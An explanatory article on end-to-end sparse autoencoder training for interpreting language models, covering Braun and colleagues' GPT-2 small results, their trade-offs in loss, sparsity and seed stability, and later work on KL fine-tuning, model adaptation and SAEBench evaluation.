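# End-to-end sparse autoencoders: Apollo Research's alternative to reconstruction training

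## Sparse autoencoders and the objection to reconstruction training, up to May 2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts that a person can understand. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers usually train an SAE to reproduce the larger network's internal signals as exactly as possible. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argued that this is the wrong goal. They instead trained SAEs to preserve the network's output, a method they called end-to-end (e2e) training. Three of the four authors worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

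### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. For every token, the model holds a vector, a list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer is called the activation there. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which Braun and colleagues ran most of their experiments, it has 768 entries. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is a running sum of the earlier layers' contributions, called the residual stream. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a direction stays in the stream until a later layer adds something that cancels it. A direction can stay in the stream without any later layer using it.

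Each number in an activation usually stands for more than one thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer language model (a neuron is one number in the activation of the layer's feed-forward part) that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Directions that aren't exactly perpendicular interfere with one another, so when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if most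 features are absent most of the time, because overlapping features are then seldom active at the same time.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and SAEs are based partly on the hypothesis that real networks store features in a similar way.

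### How an SAE works and how researchers score it

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to learn the stock. An SAE does this in two steps. Writing a for the activation, the encoder computes

f = ReLU(Wa + b)

and the decoder computes

â = Df + c.

W has one row for each feature in the SAE's dictionary, and b is a vector of offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector f holds the strength of each feature on this token, which is zero for most features. Each column of D is a feature, a direction of length one in activation space. The decoder multiplies each active feature by its strength, adds up the results and adds a constant vector c. The result, â, has the same 768 entries as a. Braun and colleagues used dictionaries of 46,080 features, 60 for each entry of a. Interpretability researchers would like to know whether these learned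 directions coincide with the model's own features, the ones the network computes with.

The standard training loss has two terms:

L = ‖a − â‖² + φ‖f‖₁

Averaging the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction gives the mean squared error (MSE). The other term in the loss, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the active features' strengths multiplied by a coefficient φ, which the researcher chooses. A larger φ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Because the penalty grows with a feature's strength, it also leads SAEs to understate the strength of the features they use. An SAE trained this way is called a local SAE because its loss involves only its own layer. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still describes reconstruction error plus a sparsity term as the usual approach.

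Researchers judge a sparse autoencoder partly by its L0, the average number of features active on one token, and by its number of alive features. A feature is alive if it activates at least once over a large sample of text, which was 500,000 tokens for Braun and colleagues, so the number of alive features is the size of the dictionary actually in use. Lower is better for both measures, other things being equal.

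Cross-entropy (CE) loss is the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. GPT-2 small has a CE loss of 3.139 on Braun and colleagues' evaluation text, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 4% for the right token. The CE loss increase is the loss after replacing a with â and running the remaining layers, minus the original loss. An increase of 0.1 means the right token typically lost about a tenth of its probability.

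KL divergence measures how much two distributions p and q over the next token differ. It is the sum over all tokens t of p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)), and it equals zero only when p and q agree on every token. It can therefore be positive even when p and q give the correct token the same probability.

### Variance and effect

The local loss does not depend on what the network does with an activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues warned in 2023 that features learned this way "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone", so they checked the features' effects on the model after training. When they switched off a feature for Arabic script, for example, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. They also replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's output and found that this preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to lowering the model's loss. Such checks counted as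 independent evidence because the training had not used downstream effects. Braun and colleagues wanted to train SAEs on those effects rather than only measure them afterwards.

Apollo Research argues that squared error rewards an SAE for explaining variance. The SAE lowers its error most by capturing the components of the activation that vary most, regardless of their effect later in the network.

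Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated components, each with mean zero. The large one has variance 9 and no effect on the output, while the small one has variance 1 and alone determines the output. The dictionary has room for one feature, and for simplicity there is no sparsity penalty and no ReLU, so the feature's strength can be positive or negative. If the feature lies along the large component, the SAE loses the small one and the expected squared error is 1. If it lies along the small component, the error is 9. Training to minimise squared error therefore keeps the large component, and the rest of the network receives a constant in place of the small one. Training to minimise the change in output would keep the small component and so preserve the network's behaviour.

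In real networks, a component's variance can be a poor guide to its effect on the output, because variance depends only on the component's size, while the effect also depends on the weights that later layers apply to it. GPT-2 small has something close to the illustration's large component at layer 10, where the direction of greatest variance is almost exactly that of the extreme activations on the first token of a text. Braun and colleagues replaced the component along this direction with its value from unrelated text at every position after the first. The KL divergence from the original output was only 0.01, less than for any other of the 30 leading directions. The local SAE still reproduced the component faithfully, and 593 of its features lay in a cluster pointing partly away from that direction, compared with two for an SAE trained on outputs and later activations. However, the intervention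 left out the first token, where the extreme values occur, so this case is less clean than the illustration.

A later experiment found the reverse, a small component with a large effect. Shi and colleagues describe this 2026 experiment, in which Gurnee and colleagues studied the vectors that represent concepts inside a model. One component accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the vectors' variance. Swapping that component between two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping everything else did so in 5%. The models were proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

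### Feature splitting

Missing a small but decisive component would matter less if a larger dictionary would learn it. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing size on the same layer. The dictionary with 512 features had one that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. They called this feature splitting. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts.

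Braun and colleagues concluded from this that extra room in the dictionary may be used to divide the data ever more finely. At the extreme, every activation could have its own feature. Such a dictionary would do very well on the local loss but explain nothing about how the network works. Its reconstruction error would be zero, with one feature active per token. Its L1 penalty would also be as low as exact reconstruction allows (leaving aside the constant c), because features have length one and their strengths must therefore add up to at least the length of the activation.

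A dictionary with one feature per activation would preserve the output perfectly as well as reconstruct the activations, so this extreme does not by itself favour training on outputs. The argument has force when the dictionary has a fixed size, because each feature used for a fine distinction in the data is then unavailable for something else. Braun and colleagues claim only that an SAE "may waste much of its fixed capacity".

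Some of the finer features are useful. In Bricken and colleagues' model, a broad feature for "the" in mathematical prose made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. A narrower one, for "the" in machine-learning text, did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". The network's predictions differ between the two, so at least some splitting reflects what the network does.

### Effects that run through the error

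An SAE's error term, a − â, is the part of the activation it fails to reproduce. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) kept the error terms in their analysis and measured them alongside the features. They used Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and local SAEs whose errors accounted for between 1 and 15% of the variance.

Marks and colleagues measured the indirect effect of each feature and error term. To do this, one runs the model on "The teacher" and compares the probabilities it gives to "is" and "are". Then one sets a single feature or error term to the value it takes on "The teachers" and measures how much the gap between those probabilities changes. There were far too many features to test one at a time, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients.

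Fewer than 100 features and error terms together accounted for most of the model's performance on matching verbs to subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But when the researchers removed the error terms in the residual stream, performance collapsed, even though those terms looked small when measured by variance. Removing the error terms elsewhere did less damage.

Braun and colleagues suggested that training for the wrong goal was "perhaps responsible". Their caution is justified, because this result could come from an SAE that had dropped small but decisive components or from one that was not very good in general. Marks and colleagues noticed that with better SAEs, a smaller share of the effect passed through the errors. This suggests that poor SAE quality caused some of the problem, which might have shrunk without any change to the training goal.

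### When the objection would not apply

Braun and colleagues wrote that training for reconstruction would do no harm if activations used "a small, finite set of ground truth features", because an SAE would then find them all, including the important ones. Sharkey, Braun and Beren Millidge had shown in 2022 that SAEs can recover known features in toy models. Whether reconstruction training does harm therefore depends largely on what real activations are made of. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features which a dictionary of unlimited size would return, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarse summary of it. On that view, feature splitting is progress towards the idealised set, but Braun and colleagues took it as a sign that their condition fails in practice.

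Even a small set of underlying features may not prevent feature splitting. Shi and colleagues report a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two underlying features, where points scatter around two centres in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower local loss than the best dictionary of two for every sparsity coefficient up to about 7, presumably because the extra features helped to reproduce the scatter. Local training can thus reward splitting features that have no real subdivisions, so the condition that Braun and colleagues offered seems too favourable to reconstruction training.

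Apollo Research wanted SAEs to find functionally important features, meaning those important for explaining the network's behaviour on its training distribution. By this definition, a feature that matters only on very unusual inputs counts for little.

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) had already trained dictionaries through their effect on the output. It put sparse codebooks inside language models. A codebook replaces an activation with the sum of the few stored vectors most similar to it. The codebooks and the model were trained together, mainly to predict the next token. A 410-million-parameter model with a codebook on every attention head correctly predicted 46.2% of tokens in Wikipedia text, compared with 50.5% for the same model fine-tuned without codebooks.

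The results were much worse when Tamkin and colleagues froze the model. Codebooks trained only on the prediction loss reached 31.2%, and those trained only to reconstruct reached 28.4%. On a small model of children's stories, reconstruction did better, reaching 51.7% compared with 47.1% for prediction. The frozen-model results therefore showed no clear advantage for training on the prediction loss. However, these variants had not been tuned thoroughly, and a codebook is a much tighter bottleneck than an SAE because its vectors can only be on or off, whereas an SAE's can vary in strength.

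Changing the model is also a drawback for interpretability, because the codebooks then describe the altered network and not the one a researcher wanted to understand. Braun and colleagues froze every parameter of the language model and trained only the SAE.

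## The end-to-end method and its results on GPT-2 small, May 2024

To train an e2e SAE, one runs the frozen language model on a text twice. The first run is normal and gives a distribution y over the next token at each position. In the second run, the SAE's output â replaces the activation a at one layer, and the remaining layers turn it into a new distribution ŷ. The loss compares the two distributions and keeps the sparsity penalty of a local SAE:

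L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁

This loss does not include the distance between a and â. The error signal passes back through the frozen later layers to the SAE.

The SAE is trained to match the model's own predictions, whereas Tamkin and colleagues trained their codebooks mainly to predict the actual next token. An SAE trained on the actual next token could lower its loss by correcting the model's mistakes. The KL loss penalizes these corrections, because the aim is to explain the model as it is.

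### Keeping the later layers on course

Matching the output leaves open how the later layers arrive at it. Braun and colleagues worried that an e2e SAE might learn a feature that exploits some transformation in a later layer which the network normally leaves unused or uses for something else. The output would then be right, but the features would describe a computation that the original network does not perform. To make this less likely, they also trained e2e+downstream SAEs, whose loss has a third term:

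L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁ + β/(N − l) · Σₖ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

Here N is the number of layers, l is the SAE's layer, and the sum runs over the later layers k = l + 1 to N − 1. The original activation at layer k is aₖ, and âₖ is the activation there when the SAE is in place. The coefficient β sets the weight of the whole term.

The sum leaves out the SAE's own layer so that the SAE can drop parts of the activation that have no function. But in a residual stream, whatever the SAE drops is also missing from later activations unless some layer would have cancelled it, and the third term penalises the resulting difference. Braun and colleagues acknowledged that the term might therefore encourage features that matter less to the output.

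### Goodhart's law

Researchers already used the CE loss increase to judge SAEs, and e2e training optimises something very close to it. One objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues replied that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to train for that directly.

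This is a fair defence of the goal, but the CE loss increase is still not the independent check it was for Bricken and colleagues. For an e2e SAE, a low increase mostly shows that the training worked. Judging whether the features are better explanations requires other evidence, such as whether people can interpret them and whether a second training run finds them again.

### Fewer features for the same loss

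Braun and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small's residual stream just before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero. They trained each SAE on 400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens, about 410 million tokens in total, from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They varied the sparsity coefficient to obtain a curve of CE loss increase against L0 for each kind, and picked three SAEs at layer 6 with similar CE loss increases for closer study.

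| Layer 6 | Local | e2e | e2e+downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Alive features | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| CE loss increase | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Length of SAE output relative to input, after the first token | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Training time on one A100 GPU | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 11 h 24 min |

The version that appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024 has the same figures. (An appendix gives CE loss increases that differ from these by 0.001.)

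The local SAE needed 2.5 times as many active features as the e2e SAE for the same loss, and 1.9 times as many as the e2e+downstream SAE, which had a lower loss. At the same L0, between 50 and 300 active features per token, both new kinds of SAE increased CE loss by less than 45% as much as the local SAE did.

That figure is for layer 6, and the advantage was smaller at layer 10, where a local SAE with 75 active features increased the loss by 0.202, compared with 0.131 for an e2e SAE with 62 and 0.144 for an e2e+downstream SAE with 70. At layer 2, where the three SAEs had about 18 active features each, the increases were 0.101 (local), 0.043 (e2e) and 0.039 (e2e+downstream). Braun and colleagues also ran a smaller check on TinyStories-1M, a million-parameter model trained on simple stories. The e2e SAEs again did clearly better than the local ones, though few of these runs included e2e+downstream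 SAEs.

The result on alive features is less solid. It holds when the SAEs have the same loss, but at layer 6 with about 40 active features each, the local SAE had 21,000 alive features and the e2e SAE had 25,000. Raising the learning rate reduced the number of alive features for all three kinds of SAE, up to a point with little increase in loss. SAEs with larger gradients during training also tended to have fewer alive features, and the e2e+downstream SAE in the table had gradients about 27 times as large as the local one's. Some of the difference in dictionary size may therefore come from training dynamics rather than the training objective.

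The new methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as local SAEs. The difference was greatest at layer 2 (12 hours 24 minutes for an e2e SAE, compared with 3 hours 45 minutes for a local one), because each training step has to run through all the layers above the SAE. Braun and colleagues also tried using more compute for local SAEs, training some with larger dictionaries of 76,800 features and others on twice as much text, but neither change noticeably improved the trade-off between L0 and loss.

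Tuning probably didn't favour the new methods either. The researchers tuned the architecture and training settings for local SAEs, then reused them for the other two kinds. They tuned the e2e+downstream loss only a little, and expected that other weightings, or a reconstruction term at the SAE's own layer, would do better. They did not run significance tests on the differences between the curves, which would have required many more training runs.

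### Different activations, similar outputs

The worry about different computations was justified for the pure e2e SAE. Its squared error was much larger than the local SAE's at every later layer, even though the two preserved the output about equally well.

Part of this error arises because the e2e SAE's output at layer 6 was, after the first token, on average only 31% as long as the activation it replaced. The e2e loss does little to discourage this shrinkage. Halving the strength of every feature halves the L1 penalty, and GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, which rescales the activation to a standard size before a layer uses it. The vector's length therefore has little effect on what the next layer computes.

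Shrinkage still distorts the residual stream, because later layers add outputs of the usual size to a vector that is now too short, which changes the balance between earlier and later contributions. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the e2e SAEs explained much more of the variance, but the overall pattern remained, so the e2e SAEs were getting directions wrong as well as lengths.

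The downstream term removed most of the extra error in later layers, where the e2e+downstream SAE's squared error was almost the same as the local SAE's. The local SAE had the advantage of roughly twice as many active features in this comparison. The downstream term helped much less at the SAE's own layer. The output there was still only 56% as long as the input at layer 6 and 32% at layer 10, and its direction was about as inaccurate as the pure e2e SAE's. The low figure at layer 10 may be partly due to tuning, since Braun and colleagues set β to 0.05 there and to 2.5 at the other two layers.

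### Features that change with the random seed

Ideally, an SAE would learn similar features whatever random weights it starts from. Braun and colleagues retrained each kind of SAE with a different random seed, which also changed the text samples. They then compared each feature in one dictionary with the most similar direction in the other. Local and e2e+downstream SAEs learned similar features both times, but pure e2e SAEs learned quite different ones.

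The pure e2e SAEs performed about equally well with either seed, so many different sets of features must be able to produce nearly the same output, and the e2e loss does not distinguish between them. This is a serious fault in a method for finding the model's own features, because the features in any one dictionary could be a result of its random initialization.

The features of pure e2e SAEs trained from different seeds differed in when they activated as well as in their decoder directions. In the online discussion of the paper, a reader measured how much the tokens that activated each feature overlapped between seeds, and found much less overlap for pure e2e SAEs than for the other kinds. The difference in directions alone would not have shown this. Many changes to an activation barely affect the output, so the directions might have drifted freely while the features still activated on the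 same tokens.

Later work showed that local SAEs can be unstable too. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the initial weights and kept the data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a close match in the other SAE. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a feedforward layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B. These SAEs used TopK, which keeps the k strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the design Braun and colleagues used, were more stable at the same sparsity. SAEs with more features shared a smaller proportion of them.

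In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared ReLU and TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other training runs. At layer 7, with a little over 60 active features per token, 81% of features in ReLU SAEs were stable, compared with 52% in TopK SAEs. But the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

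The stability of local SAEs in the 2024 experiments thus came partly from their design and size, and shouldn't be treated as a general advantage of reconstruction training. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of TopK SAEs had little effect on the model's predictions. Removing a given number of stable features did more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to lie in a smaller region of activation space that changed little between runs. Instability in pure e2e SAEs may not be as harmless, because their training selects features for their effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

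### Interpretability and behaviour on specific tasks

To measure how interpretable the features were, Braun and colleagues scored about 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation of each feature from five texts that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on other texts that strongly activated it. The feature's score measured how accurate these predictions were.

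At equal L0, the average interpretability scores of local and e2e+downstream SAEs did not differ significantly at any of the three layers. At equal CE loss, e2e+downstream features scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and by 0.10 at layer 6, but the difference at layer 10 was not significant. The gain seems to come from sparsity, since a local SAE needs about twice as many active features to reach the same loss. These tests compared only local and e2e+downstream SAEs, so they don't support the paper's claim that e2e training does not reduce interpretability for pure e2e SAEs.

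The NeurIPS version added a test of subject-verb agreement, the task on which Marks and colleagues had found that the SAE's errors had large effects. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured the correct verb form with the SAE in place, with 100% meaning the same margin as without it. Results were mixed on sentences such as "The secretary near the cars has". At layer 6 and similar L0, the local SAE scored 93%, the e2e SAE 101% and the e2e+downstream SAE 79%. At layer 10 they scored 78%, 91% and 107% respectively. Braun and colleagues found no clear pattern across tasks and layers, and concluded that e2e training had no obvious benefit here.

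At layer 6, the researchers also kept only the features with the largest effect on the task and fixed the rest at their average values. The pure e2e SAE needed comparatively few features to do well, but the e2e+downstream SAE needed about as many as the local SAE. Adding the downstream term may therefore lose some of the benefit of training the SAE to preserve the model's output.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), the latter of whom was at Apollo Research, reported more direct evidence against the method in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They moved activations along the directions of SAE features and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If e2e training finds directions that matter more to the network, moving along them should change the output more, but e2e features had no stronger effect than those of traditional SAEs. Features from sparser SAEs did have a stronger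 effect. The result is compatible with the lower loss of e2e SAEs at a given L0, since a set of features can preserve the output better without the output being unusually sensitive to each direction. But it is evidence against the interpretation that each e2e feature is individually more "functionally important".

### How much capacity local SAEs waste

If local SAEs use features to represent distinctions that the network ignores, those features should be visible in their dictionaries. Split features tend to point in similar directions, so Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The average was 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the pure e2e SAE, but only 0.04 higher than in the e2e+downstream SAE. The version that repairs the other faults therefore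 shows less of this benefit.

They also drew two-dimensional maps that placed similar features near each other. In one region of the layer 6 map, the e2e+downstream features activated on "by" or "from" in many contexts, while the local SAE had separate features for phrases such as "led by" and "stop by". Another region held 67 local features and three e2e+downstream ones, all of which promoted words that open a new sentence. But some of the distinctions between these local features are useful for prediction. One local feature activated at full stops in baking recipes and promoted "Then" and "Afterwards", while another did so in technical text and promoted "Additionally". A third region held 48 e2e+downstream features and two local ones, most of them for the marker that separates documents.

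The clearest case of waste is a cluster of 593 local features at layer 10 that point partly away from the direction of greatest variance. Some made sense individually, but they shared no theme.

The component along this direction has extreme values on the first token and is also fairly large on the markers between documents. Braun and colleagues measured how well the e2e+downstream SAE preserved this component by correlating its values before and after the SAE. The correlation was 0.996 on the first token and 0.262 at other positions, so the SAE had mostly discarded the component at those other positions, where its exact value hardly affected the output. Braun and colleagues suggested that this allowed the SAE to work without the cluster.

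However, the cluster made up less than 2% of the local SAE's roughly 33,000 alive features at layer 10. The e2e+downstream SAE had about 8,000 fewer alive features, and the cluster accounts for only about 7% of that gap.

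## Cheaper output matching and benchmark tests, 2025 to 2026

End-to-end training spread slowly after 2024. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, attributed this to the compute it requires. Training a local SAE uses the language model only to produce activations, so researchers can run the model once over a large body of text, stopping at the layer they want, and train many SAEs on the stored activations. Each step of e2e training requires a normal run of the model, a second run with the SAE in place, and a backward pass that takes about as much compute as two more runs.

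Karvonen estimated that for six SAEs at a model's middle layer, running the model could take up to 48 times as much compute in end-to-end training as in reconstruction training. The extra passes account for a factor of 4. Another factor of 2 comes from running the whole model instead of stopping halfway, and a factor of 6 is added because the SAEs can't share one set of stored activations. Total training time grows by less, since the SAE's own computations take the same time with either method. Braun and colleagues measured increases of 2 to 3.5 times on GPT-2 small, but each of their SAEs had more than half as many parameters as the model. The increase gets closer to Karvonen's estimate as the model gets larger relative to the SAE.

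End-to-end training also prevents researchers from shuffling tokens across texts. Neighbouring tokens in a text have related activations, so researchers usually mix tokens from many texts, which improves SAEs by giving each training step a more varied sample. An e2e SAE has to process whole texts in order, because the later layers compute each token's output partly from the activations of the tokens before it.

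### Adapting the model to a finished SAE

One way to avoid most of this computation is to train a local SAE as usual and then adjust the language model to work with it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) does this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that takes little compute. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction AB, the product of two thin matrices with few parameters. Chen and colleagues froze the SAE and the original weights, and trained only the corrections to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's output and the adapted model's output with the SAE in place.

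They compared this with e2e training at layer 12 of two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. All the SAEs used TopK with 64 active features. The e2e SAEs minimised only the KL divergence, like the pure e2e SAEs of 2024, but used TopK instead of the L1 penalty. The table gives the training time each method needed to reach a given CE loss with the SAE in place.

| Model | CE loss | Local SAE, adapted model | Local SAE alone | e2e SAE |
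|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 h | 59 h | 37 h |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 h | not reached | 243 h |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 h | not reached | 96 h |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 h | not reached | 156 h |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.67 | not reached | not reached | 213 h |

On Gemma-2-2B, the adapted model reached a loss of 2.57 about 20 times faster than the e2e SAE and went on to reach 2.55, which the e2e SAE never did. On Llama-3.2-1B, the e2e SAE ended with a lower loss than the adapted model. The e2e SAE also beat the unadapted local SAE on both models, even when compared by training time, despite taking longer per step.

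The e2e SAEs might have done better with more training and tuning. Chen and colleagues stopped training them after more than a week, although the SAEs did not seem to have converged, and did not tune their learning rate.

A larger drawback is that adaptation changes the model researchers want to explain, as the codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues answered that using an SAE already replaces part of the model, and that their corrections bring the combination closer to the original. They found that activations in later layers also moved slightly closer to the original ones, so the adapted model did not match the original output by distorting those layers further.

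But the method doesn't change the dictionary that the SAE learned in reconstruction training. If a local SAE has features for variation that the model doesn't use, those features remain, and the model has only adapted to what the SAE leaves out. The method therefore lowers the CE loss without addressing Braun and colleagues' objection to the features themselves.

### Output matching as a last step

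Karvonen adjusted the SAE and left the model alone. In this method, called KL fine-tuning, the SAE trains on reconstruction for most of its budget and on a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens:

L = ½(MSE + α · KL), with α = MSE/KL

The researcher recomputes α for every batch so the two terms always have the same size. Otherwise the MSE would dominate, since it was 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model and layer. The rescaling also keeps the total loss at its old size, so a sparsity coefficient chosen for reconstruction training still roughly works.

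Karvonen uses "end-to-end" for SAEs trained from the start on KL plus MSE, where the MSE is the error at the SAE's own layer. Braun and colleagues deliberately left that layer out of their e2e+downstream loss, so Karvonen's loss, unlike theirs, directly penalises an SAE for dropping parts of the activation that have no function. Neither 2025 study trained an e2e+downstream SAE, and their "e2e" results come from two different methods.

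Karvonen trained TopK SAEs with 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B for 500 million tokens each. KL fine-tuning closed 20 to 50% of the CE loss gap between the original model and the model with the SAE in place. With 40, 80 or 160 active features, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time. It would save more time in ordinary use, because the experiment did not use shuffling or early stopping even in the local phase. Fine-tuning also did slightly better in a smaller test on Pythia-160M with 80 active features.

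With 20 active features, fine-tuning did worse than full end-to-end training and had not converged. Karvonen suggested that more data or a better learning rate might fix this. The exception is still relevant to Braun and colleagues' argument about scarce capacity, because an SAE with only 20 active features per token has the least capacity to spare. With 160 active features, reconstruction training alone did about as well as full end-to-end training, though adding a short KL stage still improved the result.

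In a separate test, Karvonen dropped the MSE term and fine-tuned on KL alone. The loss on new text hardly changed, but reconstruction became much worse. Keeping the MSE term therefore hardly worsens output matching, and it keeps the SAE's reconstructions much closer to the original activations.

### A simple error in local SAEs

Karvonen got similar gains from fine-tuning the SAE, adding LoRA corrections to the language model, and placing either a small linear map or a small neural network after the SAE. The map and the network each achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning, but adding them to an SAE that had already been fine-tuned improved it very little. This suggests that the repairs all correct largely the same fault, since gains from correcting different faults should have added up.

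The fault also seems to be simple. Karvonen applied LoRA to the SAE's own weights and found that a rank-2 correction captured more than half the gain from full fine-tuning. A rank-2 correction to the decoder can move features only within a single two-dimensional plane shared by the whole dictionary, so it can shift or rescale many features together but can hardly turn a wasted feature into a useful one. Chen and colleagues, who adapted the model instead of the SAE, had similarly found that adapting only the layer directly after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers.

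Karvonen did not identify the fault. Shrinkage from an L1 penalty can't explain it, since these experiments used a TopK SAE, which has no such penalty.

Karvonen's result weakens the original case for end-to-end training. Braun and colleagues had taken the lower CE loss of their SAEs as a sign that local SAEs learn many of the wrong features. If so, closing the gap should require relearning much of the dictionary, and a rank-2 correction should achieve little. Karvonen's result implies that much of the gain in CE loss is weak evidence of which features an SAE has found. Local SAEs may still waste capacity, because full end-to-end training also left at least half of the gap open in most settings, and wasted features could contribute to what remains.

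Karvonen expected the lower loss to help most in circuit analysis, which traces a model's computation from feature to feature, because Marks and colleagues had found that the SAE's errors had large effects there. Neither Karvonen nor Chen and colleagues tested this.

### Scores on SAEBench

A lower CE loss matters to interpretability only if the features become more useful. Karvonen and others had built SAEBench, a suite of tests of what researchers can do with an SAE's features. Four of its tests matter most here:

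- RAVEL tests whether changing a few features can alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, while leaving related facts alone, such as the language spoken there.
- The absorption test looks for a general feature that fails to activate where it should because a narrower one has taken over. A feature for words beginning with S might stay off for "snake", for example, because the SAE has a separate snake feature.
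- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, with one probe for each class, such as each profession. It removes the features most important to one probe and measures whether that probe gets worse while the others keep working.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the features tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

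Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs from the SAEBench collection for 15 million tokens. ReLU SAEs improved substantially on RAVEL and on sparse probing, which tests whether one or a few features are enough to detect a concept, but they got worse on SCR and TPP. TopK SAEs changed less, improving on SCR and TPP and getting worse on RAVEL. Karvonen suggested that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because they reconstruct activations less well to begin with and suffer from shrinkage.

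SAEs trained end to end from the start scored notably lower on all four tests than SAEs trained on reconstruction, although their CE losses were comparable to those of fine-tuned SAEs. Karvonen inferred that the SAEs trained end to end may have found fundamentally different features that preserve the output about as well. This is consistent with pure e2e SAEs learning different features from different random seeds, though one might have expected the reconstruction term in Karvonen's loss to narrow the range of possible dictionaries.

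Karvonen attributed the low scores to the lack of shuffling, since each training step used a single text of 1,024 tokens. This explanation looks weak, because the reconstruction-trained SAEs in the comparison were trained on the same texts in the same order, also one at a time, and scored higher. Karvonen also fine-tuned TopK SAEs with 2 and with 32 texts per step and found only insignificant differences in their scores. End-to-end training over 500 million tokens could still be more sensitive to unshuffled data than a short fine-tuning stage, but Karvonen did not test larger batches for full end-to-end training.

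### Whether the benchmark measures the right thing

A stronger caveat from Karvonen is that SAEBench gives higher scores to SAEs whose features are cleanly separated and easy for people to use. A model's own features might be more entangled, so an SAE could describe the model more faithfully and still score lower.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the tests in *SAEBench* and found that the benchmark also has measurement problems. Chanin repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores of SAEs during training, and trained other SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Two of the tests, TPP and SCR, failed badly. When they removed 500 features, scores on both fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. When TPP removed only a few features, the standard deviation of its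 scores across runs on a single SAE was 16 to 39% of the mean. Chanin concluded that nobody should use either test to evaluate SAEs.

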